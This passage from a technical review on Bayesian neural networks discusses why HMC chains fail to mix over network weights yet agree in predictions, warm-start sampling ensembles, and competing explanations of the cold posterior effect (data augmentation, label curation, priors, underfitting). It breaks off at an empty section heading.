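Chains fail to mix over the weights of even a nine-parameter network, but they mix better in their predictions. In an experiment on 512 processors, three HMC chains made nearly the same predictions for most test images, even though some of their weights had clearly not converged. This agreement would be misleading if all three chains had missed the same part of the posterior.

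### What gets in a chain's way

Symmetry alone creates more peaks in the posterior than any chain could visit. A network with one hidden layer of 10 tanh units has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent copies of each solution. With two hidden layers of 64 units each, the count is about 5 × 10²¹⁶.

Missing these copies doesn't harm predictions, because every copy gives the same average, but missing a region that computes different functions does. Suppose one region has 60% of the probability and gives "cat" an average probability of 0.9, while another has 40% and gives it an average of 0.3. The correct average is 0.66, but a chain that never leaves the larger region estimates 0.9, however long it runs.

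Papamarkou and colleagues found a case of this in their nine-parameter network for a noisy version of XOR, in which the correct label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is near 1. Predictions from each of two HMC chains were accurate on about half of the input square and highly uncertain on the other half.

Ridges are another obstacle. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The smallest such network is f(x) = w₂ max(0, w₁x). If the only data point is x = 1 with label 1, every pair of positive weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fits it perfectly, so the likelihood has a long curved ridge. If the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the ridge is about 0.07 wide at (1, 1) and 0.025 wide at (4, 0.25). A chain taking random steps of size 0.07 would need roughly 2,000 steps to travel between these points, and steps of that size are too large for the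 narrow end.

The prior determines how quickly the posterior density falls along the ridge. With a prior variance of 1, the density at (4, 0.25) is about a thousandth of the density at (1, 1). With a variance of 10, it is about half. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) plots this kind of posterior for several activation functions and shows that the prior can join regions that otherwise look separate. The plots also show a flat area where w₁ is negative. The ReLU outputs zero there, so the likelihood is constant and does not guide a chain's moves.

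The posteriors of larger networks are also much narrower in some directions than in others. In the image classifier that Izmailov and colleagues sampled, the posterior standard deviation of most weights was close to the prior's, about 0.45. But HMC needed a step size of 0.00001, about 45,000 times smaller, to get a high acceptance rate. The step has to be small because it must suit the narrowest directions and because the numerical errors from all the weights add up.

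### Good predictions without convergence

Papamarkou and colleagues ran ten chains per sampler on four small classification problems and kept 100,000 draws from each chain. In two of the problems, a 29-parameter network identified the species of penguins or hawks from body measurements. HMC's R-hat, computed over all the weights at once, was 1.61 for penguins and 1.44 for hawks, well above any accepted threshold. But predictions from the chains were correct for 100% of the test penguins and 98% of the test hawks. Averaging the predictions of networks drawn from the prior gave only 36% and 29%, so the chains had learned a lot from the data.

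The predicted probabilities also reflected how hard a hawk was to classify. A chain using random proposals gave the correct species a probability of 0.996 for a hawk with typical measurements and 0.53 for one that looked like a different species.

Many different distributions over networks could classify every test penguin correctly, so we can't tell from these results how close the chains came to the Bayesian model average. Some of the non-convergence was harmless. On noisy XOR, for example, one weight settled near 8 in one chain and near −8 in another, which the authors attribute to symmetry.

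Missing different functions did reduce accuracy on noisy XOR. HMC chains averaged 75% accuracy, with an R-hat of 13.9. A sampler that ran ten chains together and let them swap states reached 88%, although its R-hat of 2.3 was still poor. HMC nevertheless had the larger effective sample size, at 25,448 against 4,083. Effective sample size was calculated for each chain separately, so a chain that moves freely within one region gets a high score even if it never leaves that region.

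On a fourth problem, predicting diabetes, the two diagnostics disagreed in the opposite direction. HMC's R-hat was 1.0001, but its 100,000 draws were equivalent to only 718 independent draws.

### HMC at full scale

Earlier attempts to run HMC on neural networks generally used no more than 100 leapfrog steps per proposal, while Izmailov and colleagues used tens of thousands. They wanted the most accurate posterior sample they could get, however much compute it took, to use as a reference for methods that need less compute.

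Their two main architectures were ResNet-20-FRN, a 20-layer image classifier, and a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers. The ResNet classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes, and the CNN-LSTM labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

They changed the usual image classifier to give it a well-defined posterior. Batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in the batch, so they replaced it with filter response normalisation (FRN), which treats each image separately. They replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function, which raised HMC's acceptance rate. They also left out data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) because it makes the likelihood random and hard to interpret.

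The computation ran on 512 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning. Each TPU held an equal share of the data, so the experiment used 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR training images. At every leapfrog step, the TPUs combined their results into one exact gradient.

The length of each HMC trajectory came from a simple rule:

τ = πα/2

where α is the standard deviation of the prior. On a Gaussian with standard deviation α in every direction, HMC's motion is a set of independent oscillations with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, position and momentum have swapped roles, so the new position doesn't depend on the old one. The posterior is not such a Gaussian, but the authors argued that the prior largely sets its scale, and the measured widths of most weights agreed.

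For CIFAR-10, α was √(1/5), or 0.447, so τ was 0.702. Dividing τ by the step size of 0.00001 gives 70,248 leapfrog steps per proposal, and one sample took about an hour. Each of the three chains ran for about 12 days, with the first 50 samples discarded and the next 240 kept. The whole CIFAR-10 run needed as much computation as 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary SGD run. The film-review network needed 24,836 leapfrog steps and 105 seconds per sample, and 400 samples were kept from each of three chains.

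To see how step size affects acceptance, they also ran HMC on CIFAR-10 for 50 iterations at each of four step sizes. They calculated the acceptance probability in these runs but accepted every proposal.

| Step size | Average acceptance probability | Log-likelihood of test labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
| 0.00005 | 46.3% | −0.3406 |
| 0.0001 | 22.2% | −0.3407 |
| 0.0005 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

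The predictions hardly changed when the acceptance probability fell from 46% to 22%, which supports the view that moderate errors from finite step sizes matter little for prediction. At the largest step size, the predictions became much worse, although acceptance fell by only another ten percentage points.

### How closely the three chains agreed

Izmailov and colleagues calculated R-hat for every weight and for every class probability on the test set. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. R-hat was also small for most weights, but it was very large for some, so the chains were clearly sampling different distributions in weight space.

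Even under the paper's stricter version of R-hat, a threshold of 1.1 with three chains allows the standard deviation of the chain means to reach about 0.27 times the standard deviation within a chain. For an ambiguous image, this can still be a large difference in predicted probability. For some images in the paper, a chain alternates between networks that give the correct label a probability near 1 and networks that give it a probability near 0. Suppose three chains do this and their average probabilities for the correct label are 0.37, 0.50 and 0.63. R-hat is then only 1.09, below the threshold, because the probabilities vary so much within each chain.

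The failures are also hard to interpret. A high value could mean that the chains mix slowly or that they explore separate regions. Even chains exploring the same region would typically reach 1.1 if their 240 draws carried only as much information as about 13 independent ones. Each CIFAR-10 image has ten class probabilities, so the 9% of probabilities that failed could come from a small minority of the images or from most of them.

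A more direct comparison is between the predictions of one chain and the average predictions of the other two. These predictions chose the same class for 94.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The total variation distance between them averaged 0.074. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, so with two classes, changing the probabilities from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.60 and 0.40 gives a distance of 0.10. The chains were therefore similar, but the paper's discussion goes too far in saying that there was no evidence of non-mixing in the predictions.

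For a fixed amount of computation, running two or three chains was only slightly better than running one. The authors conclude that a single chain can reach many different functions without crossing a barrier, because the posterior contains large connected regions. They plotted the posterior density on a plane through three samples from one chain. The samples appeared to sit on separate peaks, although the chain had moved between them, presumably by a route outside the plane.

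The posterior samples also beat SGD on the ordinary test sets and didn't need a temperature below 1, but neither result shows whether the chains had converged. The authors acknowledge that most of the posterior probability could lie in regions that no chain found.

### How far cheaper methods are from HMC

Izmailov and colleagues then measured how closely methods that need less compute reproduced the HMC predictions on CIFAR-10. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, to the test images.

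| Method | Same class as HMC | Total variation from HMC | Same class, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| SGHMC | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
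| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| One SGD network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. Cyclical SGHMC repeatedly raises its step size to move far, then lowers it to sample more accurately.

SGLD and the deep ensemble were about equally far from HMC, even though only SGLD is designed to sample the posterior. According to the paper's text, the deep ensemble had a smaller total variation from HMC than SGLD and SGHMC on the ordinary test images, but the paper's figures show a slightly larger one. On corrupted images, the ensemble chose the same class as HMC a little more often than SGLD and SGHMC did.

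SGLD's accuracy was 89.3%, almost the same as the 89.6% for a single HMC chain, yet it disagreed with HMC on 8.5% of the images. Comparing accuracy alone would not reveal this disagreement. SGLD was also slightly less confident than HMC, as we would expect if batch noise and finite steps spread its samples too widely.

The comparison may understate how close SGLD can get, because the authors chose its settings for validation accuracy rather than agreement with HMC. Part of SGLD's 0.110 distance may also come from errors in the HMC sample, since one HMC chain was 0.074 away from the others.

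### Diagnostics for single chains and layers

Sommer and colleagues argue in *Connecting the Dots* that the usual diagnostics are unsuitable for neural networks. They ran up to 12 chains on small regression problems, with networks of up to seven layers. They mostly used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version of HMC that sets its own trajectory length and step size.

In the first layer, each chain stayed near its own peak. In the middle layers, the weights moved widely and the peaks merged. The weights were more concentrated again in the last layer. The authors suggest that the first and last layers have less freedom because they are tied to the input and output, while units in the middle layers can exchange roles.

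This distorts R-hat, because the same gap between chains produces a lower value in a layer whose weights move more. Suppose the means of two chains differ by 1. If the standard deviation within each chain is 0.1, as it might be in the first layer, R-hat is 7.1. If the standard deviation is 5, as it might be in a middle layer, R-hat is 1.01. A network has many more weights in its middle layers than in its first, so an average over all the weights can look acceptable even when the first layer has not mixed.

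They instead cut one chain into four equal pieces, calculate R-hat as if the pieces were separate chains, and report the result for each layer. In networks that predicted well, the values were near or below 1.1. To check predictions, they average the predictions of the first s networks sampled in a chain, score the average by the log-probability it gives to held-out answers, and plot the score as s grows. Once the curve is flat, more draws from that chain change the score little.

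Both checks can detect a chain that is still drifting, but a chain stuck in one small region passes both. The authors deliberately ignore differences between chains because they think an ensemble should visit different peaks, and because they found that individual chains' predictions differed greatly even when the combined predictions were well calibrated. This is reasonable for building a good ensemble, but if the chains' predictions continue to differ, no single chain has sampled the whole posterior.

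Unlike Izmailov and colleagues, they also found that adding chains clearly improved the log-probability of the test data. Adding draws improved it too. The two studies used different networks, data and samplers, so both results may be right. A larger network may have better-connected solutions, or its individual samples may vary so much that differences between chains are harder to see.

### Starting many chains from trained networks

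Many of the chains in *Connecting the Dots* never found a network that beat a linear model, which is a low bar. With three hidden layers of 32 tanh units, only 31% and 39% of the chains beat the linear model on two of the data sets. With ReLU units, none did. HMC with fixed settings succeeded in 1% of experiments. The chains often got stuck almost immediately, for example where many ReLU units output zero.

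The remedy was to train several networks in the ordinary way and start one chain from each, which is called a warm start. The result is often called a Bayesian deep ensemble. With ReLU networks, a burn-in of 100 steps was enough, compared with 10,000 for the best chains started from scratch. With 1,000 samples, the method gave the test data a higher average log-probability than the deep ensemble did on all six data sets. Short runs were less reliable. On a concrete-strength data set, the average error with 100 samples was 0.70 and varied greatly between repetitions. With 1,000 samples it fell to 0.31, compared with 0.32 for the deep ensemble.

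Later work has made the sampling stage faster. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) combined warm starts with a microcanonical sampler, which they modified so that its running time is more predictable. This makes it easier to run many chains in parallel. Sommer and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to larger networks with a batch-based sampler.

Sommer and Rügamer argue for running chains in parallel, because one long chain gives highly correlated draws in high dimensions, while separate chains can explore at the same time. They report that sampling from a warm start now takes about as long as the initial training, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. In their example, a deep ensemble needed 35 networks to match the predictions of one chain.

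They also collect results from much larger models. For an image classifier with 73 million parameters, averaging the weights along an SGD run gave an average negative log-likelihood of 0.56, and sampling reduced it to 0.31. Sampling 218 million of the 8 billion parameters in the language model Llama 3 improved its detection of unfamiliar text but slightly raised its loss on English, from 4.20 to 4.40. These experiments show how sampling can affect predictions, but none of them measures the distance to the true posterior.

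As further support, Sommer and Rügamer cite *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek et al., 2024) as a second look at the model classes in the large HMC study, with much more emphasis on parallel chains. This work also took a lot of computation. Marek and colleagues estimate that their experiments used over 2,000 kWh of electricity, and they defend spending computation on statistical accuracy. But we can't tell from the greater emphasis on parallel chains how much of the posterior the three earlier chains missed.

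In *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*, Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026) use the training run to deal with uneven scales. The optimiser AdamW already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients. The researchers turn such statistics into fixed step-size scales for SGHMC, usually averaged over each layer for stability, and start sampling with no burn-in. Across five data sets, the best version improved measures of uncertainty by an average of 10.1% over a deep ensemble, compared with 7.3% for unscaled SGHMC. But unscaled SGHMC did best on the one language-modelling task.

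A sampler that learned its own scales during burn-in improved on the deep ensemble by only 3.8%. Its scales became very similar across chains, and Schlager and colleagues suggest that this made the ensemble less diverse. This explanation is still a guess, because they compared the scales and not the functions. Wanting chains to differ is also far from the usual goal of mixing. If each chain could move freely between solutions, the differences between chains would disappear because every chain would contain the full variety.

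Chains that stay near their starting points also give regions the wrong weights. Suppose one region has 90% of the posterior probability and its networks give a label probability 0.9, while another region has 10% and its networks give that label probability 0.2. The Bayesian model average is 0.83. If half of the training runs end in each region and every chain gets equal weight, the ensemble gives 0.55. Adding more chains makes the estimate converge to 0.55. Running the chains longer helps only if they cross between the regions.

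There is a smaller problem within each region. Training moves a network towards a minimum of the loss, but in high dimensions most of the posterior probability lies at higher loss. In a Gaussian with d dimensions, the energy is on average d/2 above its minimum. A chain started at the minimum gains this energy quickly in the narrow directions and slowly in the wide ones, so a short run with no burn-in will contain networks that are too close to the trained one.

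### If every chain misses the same region

Suppose a posterior has 30% of its probability in region A and 70% in region B, and all the chains start in A and stay there. If they mix well inside A, R-hat will be close to 1 for every prediction, the effective sample size will be large, accuracy will be stable, and Sommer and colleagues' plots will flatten out. None of these diagnostics will show that the chains missed B. R-hat near 1 on test predictions therefore shows that the chains agree about those predictions, but they may still have missed much of the posterior.

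Chains can easily all miss the same region because they usually get their starting points in the same way. If a random start has a 2% chance of leading to B, three chains will all miss it 94% of the time, and 12 chains will all miss it 78% of the time. It takes 149 chains for a 95% chance that at least one reaches B. These figures depend only on how often the starting procedure leads to B, not on B's share of the probability. Sommer and colleagues found that a dozen chains gave good results and cite earlier work in which performance levelled off early even with more than 1,200 chains. That fits a posterior with few important regions, but we would see the same pattern if all the chains missed the same important region. Warm starts don't solve this problem, since SGD may never lead to some regions however many networks we train.

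Starting chains in very different ways or using a sampler that makes different kinds of moves is a better test. On noisy XOR, a sampler that swaps states between chains found solutions that separate HMC chains had missed. R-hat had already indicated a problem in that case, because the HMC chains had missed different solutions.

Agreement between chains also depends on the inputs. Izmailov and colleagues found that one HMC chain chose the same class as the other two for 94% of ordinary test images but only 86% of corrupted ones. Corrupted images are harder to classify, so small differences between chains can more easily change the predicted class. Even so, convergence on the test set is a poor guide to convergence on unfamiliar data.

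We also can't assume without checking that the large R-hat values for some weights come from harmless symmetry. Swapping hidden units changes individual weights but not the training loss or the sum of squared weights in a layer. Chains that disagreed about either of those quantities would have to be in regions that are not copies of each other. Izmailov and colleagues report R-hat only for individual weights and predicted probabilities, so their chains may have been in equivalent copies of one region or in regions that are not equivalent.

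## Why do artificially sharpened posteriors often predict better?

Sharpening the posterior often improves predictions because it compensates for a fault in the model or in the approximation to the posterior. Researchers have produced this cold posterior effect with data augmentation, artificially curated labels and poor priors, each on its own, and also with crude approximations. Finding that a temperature below 1 predicts best therefore doesn't identify the fault, and by itself is weak evidence about whether a sampler works.

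The effect is puzzling because no prediction does better on average than the exact Bayesian model average at T = 1, provided the prior and likelihood correctly describe how the data arose. Sampling at T = 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times and tightening the prior, which ought to make the predictions overconfident.

### The original experiments

Wenzel and colleagues sampled a ResNet-20 image classifier, using 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and a CNN-LSTM review classifier, using 20,000 IMDB training reviews. Every weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1. The HMC study later used the same two kinds of network.

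Their sampler was a version of SGHMC, which gives the weights w a momentum m and updates both at every step:

m ← (1 − hγ) m − h ∇Û(w) + √(2γhT) z, then w ← w + h m

Here h is the step size, γ the friction, ∇Û the batch gradient of the energy and z a standard Gaussian vector. The temperature T appears only in the noise term. At T = 0 the noise vanishes and the update becomes SGD with momentum, so lowering T gradually changes the algorithm from posterior sampling to ordinary training.

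They added two refinements to reduce the sampling error. The first was a preconditioner that gave each layer its own scale. They updated it only once per pass through the data, which avoids most of the error caused by updating it at every step. The second was a cyclical step size. They kept one network from the end of each cycle, when the steps were smallest. On CIFAR-10, a run of 1,500 passes produced 27 networks to average.

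At T = 1, this average classified 88.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single SGD network. Its cross-entropy, the average of minus the log-probability given to the correct label, was 0.358 (lower is better). Both measures improved clearly once T fell below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the average beat both the T = 1 result and the single SGD network. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave 82.0% accuracy and a cross-entropy of 0.425, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering T also improved calibration on both tasks.

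We expect an average of 27 networks to beat a single one, so the cold result is less surprising than the failure at T = 1. However, the comparison on film reviews somewhat favored SGD, because SGD overfitted after about ten passes and the researchers reported its best test result from any pass.

Wenzel and colleagues list four earlier papers in which researchers cooled the posterior, sampling networks at temperatures below 1. In one, a coding mistake set T to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. In another, the researchers accidentally used T = 0.0045. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that predicted well at T = 1.

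### Checks on the sampler

Sampler error was an obvious possible explanation, so Wenzel and colleagues tested the sampler in several ways. They first measured its actual temperature. In an accurate simulation, the average squared momentum per weight, rescaled by the preconditioner, equals the temperature T. The exact distribution of this quantity is known, so they could calculate an interval that should contain 99% of the readings. With both refinements, the interval contained 98.9% of the readings for the image classifier and 95.4% for the review classifier. Without them, it contained only 67.6% and 38.4%.

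The weights provide a second temperature check, because the average of w · ∇U(w), divided by the number of weights, should also equal T. This value was 0.94 for the image classifier and 0.99 for the review classifier. But it was also 1.01 for an unrefined version of the review sampler whose accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Like R-hat, neither temperature check can detect a region that the chain never visits.

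They also compared their sampler with HMC on small networks of one to three layers with ten units each. They generated 100 training points from a network drawn from the prior, which guarantees that T = 1 is the best temperature on average. Both samplers did best at T = 1 and made almost the same predictions. Both used the full data set at every step, so the experiment tested the effect of their sampler's missing accept-reject step but not the effect of batch noise.

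To study batch noise, they varied the batch size on CIFAR-10 from 32 to 256, and temperatures below 1 remained best at every size. They also extrapolated the results to an infinite number of sampled networks, which gave a cross-entropy of 0.341 at T = 1, still worse than the averages at lower temperatures. Finally, they tested whether sampling destroyed some benefit of SGD's random starting point. They trained a network with SGD, sampled for 500 passes and switched back to SGD, and the network recovered its original accuracy.

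### What happens without data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on randomly flipped and shifted copies of the images and used batch normalisation, which the HMC study later avoided. When they removed both, most of the sharpened posterior's advantage disappeared. Accuracy was 87.8% at temperature T = 0.0193 and 87.1% at T = 1, and the cross-entropies were practically equal. They called the experiment slightly inconclusive but thought such departures from a proper likelihood were unlikely to explain the effect.

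Izmailov and colleagues disagreed. They ran the original code with and without data augmentation, using either batch normalisation or FRN, which replaced batch normalisation in the HMC study.

| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| FRN, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
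| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| FRN, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four percentage points with data augmentation, but without augmentation it made both measures worse, whichever normalisation the network used. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of data augmentation. But the best result in the table comes from a cooled posterior with augmentation, so leaving out augmentation to avoid the need for cooling lowers accuracy.

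Every number in the table comes from the original batch-based sampler, although later papers sometimes attribute this result to HMC. The HMC study's main temperature experiment used the film reviews, with one chain of 40 samples at each of six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, while colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, HMC at T = 1 beat SGD without augmentation, but the study didn't test whether a colder HMC chain would do better.

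Neither study augmented the film reviews, so data augmentation can't explain any cold posterior effect there. But Izmailov and colleagues could not reproduce the poor result at T = 1, even with the original code. Its default settings gave 85.5% accuracy, compared with the 81% they read from the original curves. They also point out that the original sampler had done well at T = 1 on this task with large batches, which suggests that batch noise, rather than the posterior, caused at least part of the effect.

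Cooling can also help for a different reason when the test data differ from the training data. Izmailov and colleagues sampled a small network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and added noise to the test images. With strong noise, single HMC samples at T = 1 classified about 20% of the images correctly, compared with about 60% for SGD. At T = 0.001, HMC matched SGD. The researchers attribute the gap at T = 1 to individual samples fitting the training data less well than an SGD solution does. Averaging over samples makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones.

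### How augmentation miscounts the data

*Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) explains why augmented copies of an image should not count as separate examples. Someone labelled the original image once, and every copy inherited that label, so multiplying the likelihoods of A copies would treat one judgement as A independent ones. Since an image has unlimited possible rotations, adding more copies would eventually leave the prior with no influence. Still, a common intuition is that augmentation adds data, so each image should count more than once. One of the earlier papers that cooled its posterior counted each example about five times for this reason.

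Samplers don't usually count this way, though. They replace each image with one random copy at every step, so over many steps they follow the average log-likelihood of the copies. If an image has K equally likely copies x₁ to x_K, it contributes

p(y | x₁, w)^(1/K) × … × p(y | x_K, w)^(1/K)

Each copy's likelihood has an exponent of 1/K, so the K copies together count as one example. This product isn't a valid likelihood either. Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one crop and 0.1 for another. The product is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for each class, so the two values add up to 0.6 instead of 1.

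Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) argue in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that data augmentation softens the likelihood and makes the network underfit. Lowering the likelihood's temperature strengthens it again. With K augmented copies of each image, a temperature of 1/K would give every copy the weight of a full example, which is too much because the copies overlap in content and share a label. The right weight for an augmented image is unclear and may differ between networks.

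To test whether the invalid likelihood caused the effect, Nabarro and colleagues built a valid one. Their model averages the network's predictions over the copies before taking the logarithm. In the example above, it gives "cat" and "dog" 0.5 each, which add up to 1. They sampled a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with eight copies per image, and most versions of the model still predicted better at T < 1. The only version without the effect averaged the network's raw outputs over a fixed set of copies, and it performed much worse than the others. Without augmentation, they found almost no effect, as others had.

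Their conclusion was the opposite of Izmailov and colleagues'. They argued that augmentation improves accuracy, so a model that includes it is probably closer to the truth, and the effect in that model still needs explaining. On this view, T = 1 performs well without augmentation because the model is worse. Their experiment rules out the invalid likelihood as the whole explanation, but underfitting could still contribute, because their valid likelihood still gives each image one label's worth of evidence.

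### Curated labels

In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), Aitchison attributed the better predictions of cold posteriors to the way people assemble benchmark data sets. In Aitchison's model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the data set only if they all agree. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci, Roth and colleagues explained that the likelihood of an image should then be p(y | x, w)^S, which is equivalent to cooling the likelihood to T = 1/S.

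Suppose two possible networks classify a picture of a cat, and the only classes are "cat" and "dog". Network A gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and network B gives it 0.6.

| | Network A | Network B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person says "cat" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Three people all say "cat" | 0.9³ = 0.729 | 0.6³ = 0.216 | 3.4 |
| Three people agree on either label | 0.730 | 0.280 | 2.6 |
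| The label is "cat", given that they agree | 0.999 | 0.771 | 1.3 |

With one label per picture, ten such pictures favour A by a factor of 58. With three agreeing labellers per picture, the factor is about 190,000. Using three copies of each picture with a single label would produce the same exponent and factor, but this would be unjustified because a copied label adds no information.

The last two rows of the table show where the exponent of 3 comes from. Most of the extra evidence for A is the agreement, which is more probable under A than under B. Disagreement is also evidence. Its probability is 0.27 under A and 0.72 under B, so every discarded picture would favour B. The simple exponent leaves those pictures out, which overstates the case for confident networks. Noci and colleagues note that the match between S and 1/T is only approximate without the discarded data.

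The same calculation bears on an older argument about whether a cold posterior is Bayesian. Wenzel and colleagues objected that p^(1/T) is not a probability distribution over the classes, since its values add up to less than 1. They could assign the missing probability to an extra outcome that never happens, but they rejected this as un-Bayesian. In Aitchison's model, the extra outcome happens whenever the labellers disagree and the picture is thrown away.

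Aitchison found that cooling helped less when the labels were noisy, which supports the theory that cooling stands in for clean labels. But the theory is hard to reconcile with the temperatures that work best. A best temperature between 0.01 and 0.2 would require between 5 and 100 labellers, all in agreement. Noci and colleagues could produce a benefit from cooling by curating labels artificially, but they didn't find one in a real curated data set. Real curation is also usually less strict than in the model, which should make the effect weaker.

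### A likelihood that expects noisy labels

Curation is one reason labels may be cleaner than the model assumes. Adlam and colleagues (2020) studied this mismatch more generally, using Gaussian process regression, where a formula gives the exact posterior. They still found a cold posterior effect when the model overestimated the noise in the data.

A sharpened posterior can predict better when a regression model overestimates the noise. Suppose the noise has variance 1 but the model assumes 4. The log-likelihood of a prediction f for an observation y is −(y − f)²/8 plus a constant. Cooling the likelihood to T = 1/4 multiplies this by four, so the squared-error term becomes −(y − f)²/2, which is correct for a variance of 1. This example doesn't involve a sampler, so the effect can't always be a sampling error.

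A regression model has a noise variance that the user can change, but the usual classification likelihood has no such setting. Kapoor and colleagues analyze this likelihood under the assumption that every set of class probabilities is equally plausible beforehand. After one label is observed, its average probability is 2/(C + 1), where C is the number of classes. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, this is about 2%, even though the network has seen the image's label.

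Cooling the likelihood changes this to (1 + 1/T)/(C + 1/T), or about 50% for T = 0.01. So a cold posterior can better express the belief that almost all the training labels are correct. Kapoor and colleagues also built a likelihood with an explicit noise setting, based on the Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities. At T = 1, it matched or beat cooling on image classification, even with augmentation.

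Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the 2% figure leaves out the prior over the weights. A wide prior can already favour confident predictions. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this is why their HMC results hardly changed when they increased the prior variance. The amount of label noise implied by the model therefore depends on the network's architecture and prior as well as the likelihood.

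In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek and colleagues put the missing confidence into the prior. Their practical version favours networks that make confident predictions, and at T = 1 it performed nearly as well as a cold posterior. This can work because the third row of the table above, the probability that the labellers agree, depends on the network and the picture but not on the label, so it can act as a prior that favours confident networks. Multiplying it by the last row gives exactly the cooled likelihood.

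### Poor priors

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was the cause. When they drew ResNet-20 networks from it, each one assigned nearly all the CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, which a sensible classifier wouldn't do. The benefit of sharpening also grew as they made networks deeper or wider, which fits the idea that the prior matters more when there are many weights relative to the amount of data. But neither changing the prior's variance nor scaling it to the size of each layer removed the benefit.

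Noci and colleagues tested whether the prior or curation causes the effect. The log-likelihood in the energy is a sum over n examples, while the log-prior appears once, so the prior has more influence when n is small. If a poor prior is the cause, the effect should get stronger on smaller random subsets of the data. It should stay the same if curation is the cause, because the number of labellers per image doesn't change. They report a strong link between the effect and the prior in this test.

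That fits a theoretical result, cited in *Priors Matter* (2025), that temperature stops affecting predictions in large samples under certain conditions. The paper is about reinforcement learning, where an agent starts with little data and collects more as it acts. On simplified Atari games, Bayesian agents did better the colder their posterior was.

A better prior doesn't reliably bring the best temperature closer to 1. In *Bayesian neural network priors revisited* (2021), Fortuin and colleagues found that priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian improved fully connected networks and reduced the benefit of sharpening. For convolutional networks, priors that correlated neighbouring weights improved accuracy but could increase that benefit, as Nabarro and colleagues point out. Kapoor and colleagues add that in one of these experiments, the benefit without augmentation was only about 0.25 percentage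 points of accuracy.

The HMC study also found little evidence that Gaussian priors are bad. On film reviews at T = 1, Izmailov and colleagues got 86.6% accuracy with a Gaussian prior, 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior and 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians. They think the architecture has much more influence than the prior on which functions a network is likely to compute. However, even an odd prior can do little harm if the data outweigh its effect on the predictions that matter.

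### Underfitting

Noisy-label likelihoods, softened likelihoods and some poor priors all make the networks in the posterior fit the training data too loosely. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a misspecified model produces the cold posterior effect only when the posterior underfits.

A short calculation shows how fit and temperature are related. Cool only the likelihood, with β = 1/T, and let L(w) be the log-likelihood of the training data and L*(w) that of the test data. Averaged over the sampled networks, they change with β as follows:

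d E[L]/dβ = Var(L)  and  d E[L*]/dβ = Cov(L, L*)

A variance is never negative, so cooling always improves the average fit to the training data. It also improves the average fit to the test data as long as networks that fit the training data better also fit the test data better. This is usually true when the posterior underfits. Once the networks begin to overfit, the covariance between training fit and test fit can turn negative, and further cooling then worsens the average fit to the test data.

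These formulas describe individual sampled networks. The Bayesian model average also benefits from disagreement between the networks, and cooling reduces that disagreement. The best temperature for the average can therefore be higher than for a single network. This could explain why HMC at T = 1 does well on ordinary test images even though its individual samples fit worse than SGD-trained networks.

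We can predict that cooling will help when the posterior underfits, but that doesn't explain why it underfits. A researcher who finds a best temperature of 0.1 still has to work out whether the prior, the likelihood or the data augmentation is the cause. Noci and colleagues produced the benefit from cooling with each of these alone, and they doubt that a single fix will work everywhere. Arbel and colleagues conclude in their review that nobody has fully explained the effect.

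### When the sampler is too hot

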